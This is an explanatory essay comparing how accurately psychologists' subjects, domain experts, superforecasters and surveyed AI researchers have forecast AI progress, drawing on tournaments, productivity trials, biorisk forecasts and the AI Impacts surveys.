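The example assumed that the expert's forecasts were noisier than the generalist's. Psychologists have found a reason to expect this, at least when people receive more information than they can use well.

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges, some of them practicing clinical psychologists, a patient's life story in four installments. After each one they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the patient and said how confident they were. With five options per question, guessing would get 20% right. The judges' accuracy rose from 26% after the first installment to 28% after the last, while their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%.

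By the end, the judges knew slightly more, but their probabilities were worse. If a judge had stated the group's average confidence on every answer, the Brier score, where higher is worse, would have risen from about 0.20 to 0.26.

Later studies found similar results. In the 1970s, eight experienced horse-race handicappers predicted races using five pieces of information about each horse, then more, up to 40. Their confidence rose but their accuracy didn't. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which more information increased confidence more than accuracy. In one, college football experts predicted games, according to The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011). Tsai and colleagues think people don't allow for how little of the extra information they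 can use.

Familiar details can make forecasts less accurate. In a betting experiment described in *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), sports fans earned less money when they knew the teams' names, but still believed the names had helped them. A team name reminds fans of old games, star players and loyalties, which can distract them from the statistics. AI researchers have many similar memories, such as news of a delayed training run, an impressive demonstration or a colleague's enthusiasm. All of these may seem relevant to when a model will pass a test, but some will not help predict it.

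These findings don't mean that ignorance is better. Three studies in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* found that people who were more willing to consider evidence against their views collected more information and so made better predictions. Overconfidence isn't inevitable either. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project were overconfident by only about three percentage points, and training and teamwork together cut that to one. These forecasters received scores over several years, while nobody told Oskamp's judges how accurate their answers were. Most AI researchers are closer to Oskamp's judges in that respect.

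### The inside view

Knowing a case in detail can bias a forecaster. People who take what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the "inside view" forecast from the plans, obstacles and other details of the case itself. People who take the "outside view" start from how similar cases turned out.

Kahneman's best-known example is a textbook that he and colleagues wrote for Israeli schools. About a year in, each of them privately estimated how long the rest would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years, but the book took eight more. After collecting the estimates, Kahneman asked Seymour Fox, the team's specialist in curriculum design, how similar teams had done. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished, and that none had finished in less than seven years.

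Fox was a domain expert and the only person there who knew the base rate, which was the most useful information available. He didn't think to use it, and his estimate was as optimistic as everyone else's. A generalist with no opinion about textbooks would probably have asked about other teams first, because they had nothing else to base an estimate on.

With AI, the inside view could make experts too optimistic or too pessimistic. An engineer who knows which improvements are coming in the next model might overlook the usual delays and expect a milestone too early. A researcher who knows the ways current models fail might expect it too late, because they overlook how often earlier failures disappeared with the next generation.

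The outside view is harder to apply to AI than to the textbook, because forecasters have to decide which past cases are similar. For a question about a mathematics test, they could look at how quickly scores rose on earlier tests, how often companies met their announced dates, or how long past predictions of human-level AI took to fail. These comparisons would give very different answers, and choosing well among them takes some domain knowledge.

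Generalists may also use the wrong base rate. Superforecasters showed little bias on questions where the status quo held four times out of five. Tetlock says that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. Betting on the status quo corrects the short-term error, but it could bias forecasts of an AI test whose scores climb every few months. In scored AI tournaments, both superforecasters and domain experts have often expected too little progress.

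### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting the failures of expert judgment, while Gary Klein studied its successes, such as fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the two psychologists largely agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain patterns that predict what happens next, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those patterns through long practice with quick, clear feedback. An expert's confidence isn't a good guide, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition is met.

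Weather forecasters meet both conditions. They state a probability of rain and find out the next day whether it rained. Gardner and Tetlock describe them as among the best-calibrated professionals ever studied. But their accuracy falls for forecasts more than a few days ahead, and beyond a week they do little better than chance. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasting at the other extreme, where practice doesn't help much because the patterns are too weak and the feedback comes too late.

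AI forecasting includes questions of both kinds.

| What the expert predicts | Are there regular patterns? | Is there quick, clear feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a change to a model's training will improve it | Often | Yes, within days or weeks |
| The best score on an established test in six months | Sometimes, while a trend lasts | Yes, for people who write down their forecasts |
| Which new abilities the next generation of models will have | Few so far | Slow, and people may disagree about the answer |
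| When AI will be able to do most human jobs | Unknown | None yet |

An engineer who runs experiments every week has good reason to trust a hunch about the next one. Questions about test scores a few months ahead come close to meeting the conditions for trusting a hunch, but only for people who record a probability and check it later. Without a record, hindsight distorts people's memory of their forecasts, and they can't learn from mistakes they don't remember making. Collins reports that many of Tetlock's experts remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they really had.

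Kahneman and Klein also warn that professionals can be skilled at some parts of their work but not others, and may not know which are which. An AI researcher who is usually right about experiments could easily feel just as confident predicting the date of human-level AI, which nobody has had any practice doing.

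## Experts and superforecasters scored on AI questions

Enough AI forecasts have resolved for researchers to compare domain experts and superforecasters on the same questions. Both groups underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests, and superforecasters were further off. But in trials that measured how much AI helped people do a job, most forecasters overestimated the benefit. Superforecasters made predictions for one of those trials and were more accurate than the specialists.

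### The 2022 tournament

For the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were domain experts and half superforecasters. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages over four months, with incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants made their last changes in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

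By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and chance could easily produce a gap that small. A sample of the educated public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

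The groups differed more on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
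| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave these outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but they still thought each one unlikely.

Expecting more progress sometimes made experts less accurate than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $3.50 among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median forecast was 0.60 million among experts and 0.32 million among superforecasters.

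In both fields, the experts expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did. This made the experts more accurate about AI, which advanced quickly, and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture, which didn't. If optimists are more likely to enter a field, the experts' better AI forecasts may be partly due to optimism as well as knowledge.

### What four related questions can prove

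All four AI outcomes depended on how fast language models would improve. The models that did unexpectedly well on the written tests were earlier versions of the kind that reached gold standard at the olympiad. Someone who underestimated in 2022 how fast the models would improve would probably have missed all four outcomes, so the four misses are not fully independent.

If each percentage in the table is the group's probability of at least that much progress, the experts' probability was 2.3 times the superforecasters' on MATH, 3.5 times on MMLU, 2.2 times on QuALITY and 3.7 times on the olympiad. Multiplying these ratios, which assumes the questions were independent, gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. If all four were really the same question, the odds would be only about 3 to 1, the size of one typical ratio.

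Someone who had trusted superforecasters twice as much as experts on AI should then trust the experts about 32 times as much as the superforecasters in the first case, but only about 1.4 times as much in the second. The second case is probably closer to the truth. Even its 3 to 1 ratio is a little generous to the experts, because it measures progress against the scores AI reached, which nobody had picked out in advance.

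An earlier contest, run from 2021 to 2023 by Berkeley machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, gave a similar result. It collected forecasts of AI scores on tests that included MATH. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, AI experts and superforecasters both guessed too low, and the superforecasters, recruited through the forecasting company Hypermind, were furthest off. The Metaculus crowd's and Steinhardt's own forecasts were the best calibrated. By the second year the machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

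That second year is some of the better evidence that domain knowledge helps. Both groups could see how wrong the first forecasts had been, but only the researchers seem to have learned from those errors. The contest isn't fully independent of the tournament, though, since it covered some of the same years and at least one of the same tests.

Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. Forecasters had correctly anticipated a large rise, since the record had recently been 2%, or 24% counting OpenAI's then-new o3 model. Their forecasts were too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks (60% against 72.6%), and on the hacking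 exercises in Cybench (62% against 82%).

### Why simple rules beat individual forecasters

Individual experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat either the no-change baseline or the trend baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly.

Suppose a tournament has twenty questions about events that each have a 2% chance of happening, and none of them happens. The no-change rule gives each event a 0% chance and gets a perfect Brier score of 0. A forecaster who correctly says 2% scores 0.0004. A noisier forecaster, who says 0% half the time and 10% the other half, averages 0.005. The rule scores best because it has no noise and none of the unlikely events happened during the tournament. If one had happened, the rule would have received the worst possible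 score on that question.

The no-change rule must have underestimated scores on the AI tests by the full amount they rose. It won overall because of the other questions, so its win doesn't show that it forecasts AI well.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move from the 50th percentile to about the 84th. When some forecasts are too high and others too low, the middle one is often close to the truth. The median is also less sensitive to extreme forecasts than the mean. Suppose five people predict that a model will score 40, 45, 50, 55 and 95. The median is 50, and it would still be 50 if the last person had said 60. The mean is 57 because the forecast of 95 pulls it up.

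There is weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend. Taking the median didn't correct the forecasts about AI, because nearly all of them were too low.

### Forecasts about AI and biology

Experts can know a lot about one part of a question but little about the part that matters more to the forecast. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters how AI might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The specialists worked in biology or biosecurity, and most had doctorates.

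One forecasting question was when an AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts.

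Most participants, both specialists and superforecasters, expected a model to match the best team on the test only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The biologists knew how hard the test was for people, but the answer depended on how quickly language models were improving, and they had no special knowledge of that.

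The mistake affected a more important forecast. The median specialist put the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the best virologists. The specialists believed such a model was years away when they gave the lower figure, but by their own reasoning the risk was closer to 1.5% almost as soon as they had answered.

Biologists also overestimated AI. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from summer 2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how many novices would finish all three core tasks. The table shows the median forecasts.

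| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median was between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The virologists did worst, although they knew the most about the laboratory work. Most of their error was in their forecasts for novices. They expected 30% to succeed without AI, more than four times the true share, and expected AI to raise that by only a third. People who have done a procedure for years may forget how hard it is to learn. The superforecasters were nearly right about novices working without AI, but expected AI to double the success rate.

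Chance could explain these differences, since there were only 17 virologists and none of the comparisons between groups was statistically significant. The number of successes in the trial was also small, about five people in one group and four in the other.

### The trial of experienced programmers

METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, ran another trial that surprised specialists. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developers could use AI on each task.

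Economists and machine learning experts also forecast the result, after reading a detailed description of the study. Some of the machine learning experts worked at leading AI companies. Each forecaster could earn up to $50, or $100 in about a third of cases, and earned less the further off their forecast was. The table shows the forecasts and the result for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

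| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

Economists, machine learning experts and the developers themselves all expected AI to save time, but the developers took longer when they could use it. The uncertainty range for the slowdown is 2% to 39%, and even a 2% slowdown is far from the forecasts. Machine learning expertise gave no visible advantage, since those experts were as wrong as the economists. The developers' forecasts were the closest, but even after the study they thought AI had saved them time.

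The developers knew their own work. Their time estimates had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they used AI. But a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way, so they could have used AI for years without finding out that it was slowing them down.

Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown. The developers knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The projects were large and complicated, and the AI tools lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down. The tools were unreliable, so developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions. Because developers expected AI to help, they may have used it even when it didn't. Most of these causes would matter less on a small, new project. The experts may have been thinking of AI's high test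 scores, or of earlier studies in which AI sped up simple programming tasks by as much as 56%.

METR started a larger study in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call the new data unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, mainly because more developers were declining to take part. A larger share of developers than before said they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, and pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50.

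METR's (2026) raw results suggest that AI had started to save developers time. Ten developers from the first study finished tasks in 18% less time when they could use AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

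The first study may have had a milder version of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. That could have made AI look worse than it was, but probably not by enough to make the forecasts accurate, since they were off by about 57 minutes on a 100-minute task.

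The 2025 forecasts were still wrong, since they were about the tools of early 2025, but the follow-up suggests that the experts predicted a change too early. Anyone who expected AI to keep slowing developers down would have been wrong within about a year.

Self-reports are still hard to interpret. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but respondents' estimates of how much more value they produced were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR thinks this may be because they remembered the earlier gap between belief and measurement, though they could be overcorrecting.

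METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave all participants the same task, making a program run faster, and randomly assigned each person to one of two Anthropic models. People using the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The study compared two models, so it can't show how much time either saves compared with no AI.

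### Todd's comparison over 18 months

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares forecasts with AI's progress on a longer list of measures in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress over the past 18 months the most, and that AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

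Todd checked two sets of personal forecasts. The first came from an article published in March 2025 that projected figures for the end of 2026 from current trends. Todd counts about three of these as on track and three or four as too slow. The second set came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Todd joined in August 2025, so it could be compared with other forecasters' predictions.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
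|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take people | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
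| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

On the two test scores, Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel. The survey that Epoch AI checked had correctly predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025, yet in August 2025 most of the panel expected less than 32% for the end of 2026. The two questions may have used different scoring rules.

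Almost nobody foresaw how fast AI would progress in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million reward. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem like that in about 2054.

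Todd gives two reasons for guessing too low. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether that would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one. Todd also underrated how fast scores can rise once they start to double. If a year of progress takes a score from 2% to 4%, a similar year might later take it from 10% to 20%, while adding the same two points would give only 12%. Todd reports making more accurate forecasts after correcting both mistakes.

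A generalist who starts from the status quo would be likely to make both mistakes, since avoiding them takes some knowledge of AI.

Todd's comparison is informal. Todd did the scoring, without using Brier scores, and says the panel forecasts were rushed. Of the five forecasts Todd checked, three were within the range given and two were much too slow. Most of the measures also depend on how fast AI models improve, so they have the same problem as the tournament's four questions.

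The date of the comparison also matters, because checking end-of-2026 forecasts in October turns up underestimates first. Once a model scores 40%, a forecast of 30% is already too low, but a forecast of 90% can't be shown to be too high until the year is over. Todd's own forecast that leading AI companies would have $225 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026 may be too high, but it hadn't yet failed.

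### Whether to defer to superforecasters on AI

Superforecasters tend to give an AI catastrophe a much lower probability than worried AI specialists do. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progresses very fast, argues that superforecasters' opinions on AI should change almost nobody's mind.

Larsen thinks people should defer to someone who has a good record on the exact subject, comes from a field that reliably selects for being right, makes arguments that hold up, or is honest and much smarter than they are. Larsen thinks superforecasters fail all of these tests on AI. Their forecasts of AI test scores were much too low. Larsen doesn't think becoming a superforecaster selects for good judgment nearly as strictly as mathematics selects for being right about mathematics. The superforecasters Larsen had met seemed reasonable but knew little about AI, and relied on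 arguments such as that new technologies rarely cause extinction.

The evidence on test scores supports the first point. Larsen also said that the best entrants in an open forecasting contest about AI in 2025 looked like specialists in AI risk, but acknowledged counting only familiar names and not knowing whether any superforecasters had entered. Larsen doubted that superforecasters would have done well on real-world effects such as revenue, but knew of no forecasts to check. Todd's comparison includes one such forecast, which was too low, but by months rather than years. The laboratory trial had the opposite result, with superforecasters ahead of the specialists.

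Some forecasters agree with Larsen. A former Metaculus employee recalled that many professional forecasters hardly knew the arguments for AI being dangerous and weren't curious about them. Such impressions depend on whom people met, but readers can check them against 17 superforecasters' reviews of a report on AI risk, which Good Judgment has published. Another forecaster guessed that 30% to 60% of full-time AI safety workers would qualify as superforecasters if they put in the time. If that's even roughly right, the title "superforecaster" partly reflects who chose to enter tournaments.

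The main reply in favor of superforecasters is that nobody has a proven record on AI's long-run effects. These depend on technical progress, regulation and how fast businesses adopt AI, and no specialist has been tested on all three together. With so little feedback, everyone's confident theories deserve less trust, including the specialists'. On this view, superforecasters are a sensible starting point and people should move from there toward specialists with better records, so the disagreement is about how far to move. The person who made this reply wanted someone to work through the mathematics. That is hard because the tournament's results favor the experts by 3 to 1 or by 65 to 1, depending on how closely the questions are related.

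The same critic thought Larsen's reasoning was partly circular, because it uses Larsen's own views about AI to judge that superforecasters reason badly about AI. Larsen replied that people have to judge arguments somehow, and that the real disagreement is over which past cases to compare AI with. Forecasting scores can't show whether AI is more like earlier technologies, which would suggest little danger, or more like the arrival of a smarter species, which would suggest a lot.

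Both sides also worry about people copying each other's opinions. Larsen thinks a group learns more when its members work out their own views, because people who defer to others adopt opinions without the reasons behind them. The critic points out that AI safety researchers read and talk to each other, so their independent views may not be very independent.

It might be more useful to ask which questions to defer on than whether to defer at all. One forecaster in the exchange imagined a range from geopolitics, where superforecasters have proved themselves, to chess, where anyone would ask a chess player. Predicting next year's score on an AI test seems closer to chess, while predicting whether governments will restrict AI seems closer to geopolitics. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe this century involves both kinds of question.

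Accuracy on short-range questions hasn't helped to settle the long-range ones. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the 2022 participants' short-range scores with their estimates of the risks by 2100 and found correlations that were all close to zero. Superforecasters may be moving toward the specialists. According to the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, both groups on its panel had raised their expectations of AI's impact by spring 2026.

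The tournament's next batch of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superhuman AI, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

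## Surveys and panels of AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers reach thousands of people, while tournaments test at most a few dozen experts on any one subject. The surveys go back to 2016, so many of the answers can now be checked. But respondents put in much less effort than tournament participants. The largest survey took a median of 16 minutes, and the organizers paid $50 whether or not the answers turned out right.

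### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey, which 352 machine learning researchers answered, 21% of those contacted. The main question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each researcher gave three estimates, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each researcher's estimates and averaged the curves.

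AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with nearly identical questions. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the three rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| Year of survey | Researchers | Even chance that AI can do all tasks | Even chance that AI can do all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

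Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which surveyed researchers expected AI to be able to do all tasks moved by only one year. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and by October 2023 the expected date was 13 years earlier.

Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in late 2019, though they reworded many of the questions. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers new to the survey gave a combined date of 2060 for human-level AI, much like the 2016 group. But those who had also answered in 2016 moved their combined date from 2062 to 2076.

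*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' report on the 2024 round, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". This is probably the survey Todd cited on when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems.

### Which milestones came early

Each round also covers specific milestones, from folding laundry to winning a mathematics contest. The blogger Scott Alexander graded 32 of them in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The table shows the median forecast dates for seven, and the year AI reached each one, in Alexander's judgment.

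| Milestone | Median date in 2016 survey | Median date in 2022 survey | When it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions using the web | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Explain its own moves in computer games | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
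| Beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

Alexander counts six milestones that came earlier than the 2016 survey's median date and six that came later. The early ones mostly involved language or code, and several of the late ones involved games or robots. Alexander calls the 2016 group's accuracy "mind-boggling".

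Nine milestones in the 2022 survey came early and none came late, but the earliest median date was 2024, so no milestone could have been late when Alexander graded them. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon, which is stronger evidence that they forecast poorly.

Three of the nine had happened before the 2022 survey began. The AI system Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, for example, but AI Impacts kept the poker question so that the two surveys would match. Some respondents may have assumed that they had misunderstood a question about something AI could already do. That can't explain the errors on the five milestones that ChatGPT reached a few months after the survey, which researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

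Alexander suspects that many people answer with a number of years that sounds reasonable, regardless of when they are asked. If "hard but possible" always becomes "about seven years", the forecast will be accurate for a milestone that is seven years away and badly wrong for one that is a few months away. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the typical milestone's median date moved three years later. It would not have moved if researchers had kept their original dates, and it would have moved six years if they had given the same number of years both times.

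Predicting the order in which AI will reach milestones is a separate task from predicting the dates. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order the 2022 group expected and the actual order. That estimate is rough because AI had reached so few of the milestones, but it gives little sign that researchers could judge which tasks were hard for AI.

AI researchers' forecasts were especially poor on mathematics. In 2016, their median forecast was that AI would take 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students, and 43 years to routinely prove theorems worth publishing in top journals. In 2023, researchers still expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a famous open problem in mathematics, but AI solved one within three years.

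### How the wording changes the answer

The AI Impacts surveys include one question about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another about when they will be able to do every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be nearly the same. But in 2023 the forecast date for occupations was 69 years later than the one for tasks, and the gap was more than 60 years in every round.

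Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for the full automation of occupations than of tasks. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a particular difficult job may have made full automation seem further away.

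A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Grace and colleagues asked half the 2023 respondents for the year by which a milestone had a 50% chance of happening, and the other half for the chance that it would happen within a given number of years. Someone who answers "2040" to the first question should answer "50%" when the second is about 2040. For the milestone covering all tasks, respondents who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, while the probabilities given by the others implied 34 years. The survey's published forecast of 2047 combines the two groups.

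Changing the wording of the question moved the forecast by more years than all the developments in AI between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, including the release of ChatGPT.

Researchers also estimated how far their own field had come toward human-level ability since they joined it. Grace and colleagues extrapolated from each person's reported rate of progress and found that the median field would reach human level in 19 years. This is close to the 24 years researchers gave when asked directly about all tasks, but far from the 93 years they gave for all occupations.

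*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the further choices needed to turn the answers into one date. Three points don't determine a whole curve, so the analyst has to choose its shape between and beyond them, and then choose how to combine thousands of differing curves.

Alexander's explanation for the wording effects is that most respondents had no settled view and made one up on the spot. Consistent with this, only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive, and about 200 gave impossible answers in which the probability fell over time, such as a 50% chance by one year and a 30% chance by a later one. The researchers left these answers out. Grace and colleagues count the wording effects as evidence that AI researchers aren't accurate forecasters across the range of questions they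 answered.

A larger sample doesn't remove the effect of a question's wording, because the wording shifts the answers of everyone who reads it in the same direction. The 2023 survey had almost four times as many respondents as the 2022 survey, and the answers to the two wordings still differed by 17 years.

### Who gives earlier dates

In the 2016 survey, neither seniority nor citation count predicted when a researcher expected human-level AI to arrive. The 2023 survey gave the same result, but with only 36 to 65 people in each quarter of the range, it could have detected only a large effect. If experience helped researchers see when human-level AI would arrive, we might expect senior and junior researchers to give different dates. However, both comparisons are of average dates, so senior researchers' answers could still have been less noisy.

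Where researchers had studied made a much bigger difference to their forecasts. In 2016, those with a first degree from Asia gave AI an even chance of being able to do all tasks within 30 years, while those with one from North America gave it 74 years. After adjusting for gender, seniority, citations and question wording, Grace and colleagues found that the North American group's dates were still nearly three times as far away. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia gave dates about 11 years earlier than everyone else. Researchers in both places read the same papers and attend the same conferences, so the gap probably has more to do with culture than with technical knowledge.

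Speciality didn't matter much either. In a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, robotics researchers gave a median date of 2065 and AI researchers 2061, compared with 2057 for the machine learning researchers in the 2016 AI Impacts survey. In 2023, authors from four newly added publications gave almost the same dates as authors from the two original conferences.

The surveys may underrepresent the people with the best information. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, industry researchers were 61% as common among people who answered as among people who didn't. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited.

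### Do optimists choose to work on AI?

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* gives a reason to expect AI researchers' forecasts to be too early. A person's forecast depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on general optimism, and optimists are more likely to enter the field. Suppose that, among equally informed people, half are optimists who expect human-level AI in 20 years and the other half expect it in 60. If the optimists are three times as likely to become AI researchers, the researchers' average forecast will be 30 years, against 40 for the whole group, even though the researchers know no more than the others.

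AI Impacts uses past predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. People working on AGI expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than other AI researchers, who expected it earlier than people outside the field. The groups were small, with 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers since 2000. AI Impacts acknowledges that expertise could explain the differences, but concludes that the predictions are probably decades too early.

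So far, researchers have more often predicted AI milestones too late than too early. Respondents to the 2022 survey failed to foresee milestones that were months away, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts in its 2022 tournament underestimated AI's test scores. These results don't disprove the selection argument, because the date of human-level AI is still unknown and the argument compares researchers with equally informed people outside the field. If well-informed people in general predicted dates 20 years too late, and selection made researchers' dates ten years earlier, researchers would still be ten years too late, but closer than everyone else. This may partly explain why experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI.

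Some groups may also attract more pessimists. In the 2023 survey, 71% of researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues point out that the thinking might have caused the worry or resulted from it.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

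The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast 2025, recruiting them mainly through X and its newsletter. The 421 respondents were mostly junior people in AI: 73% had some experience in the field, and 80% of those had five years or less. They expected far faster AI progress than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did. Half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, compared the survey's forecasts with the year's results.

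| Measure | Value when people forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
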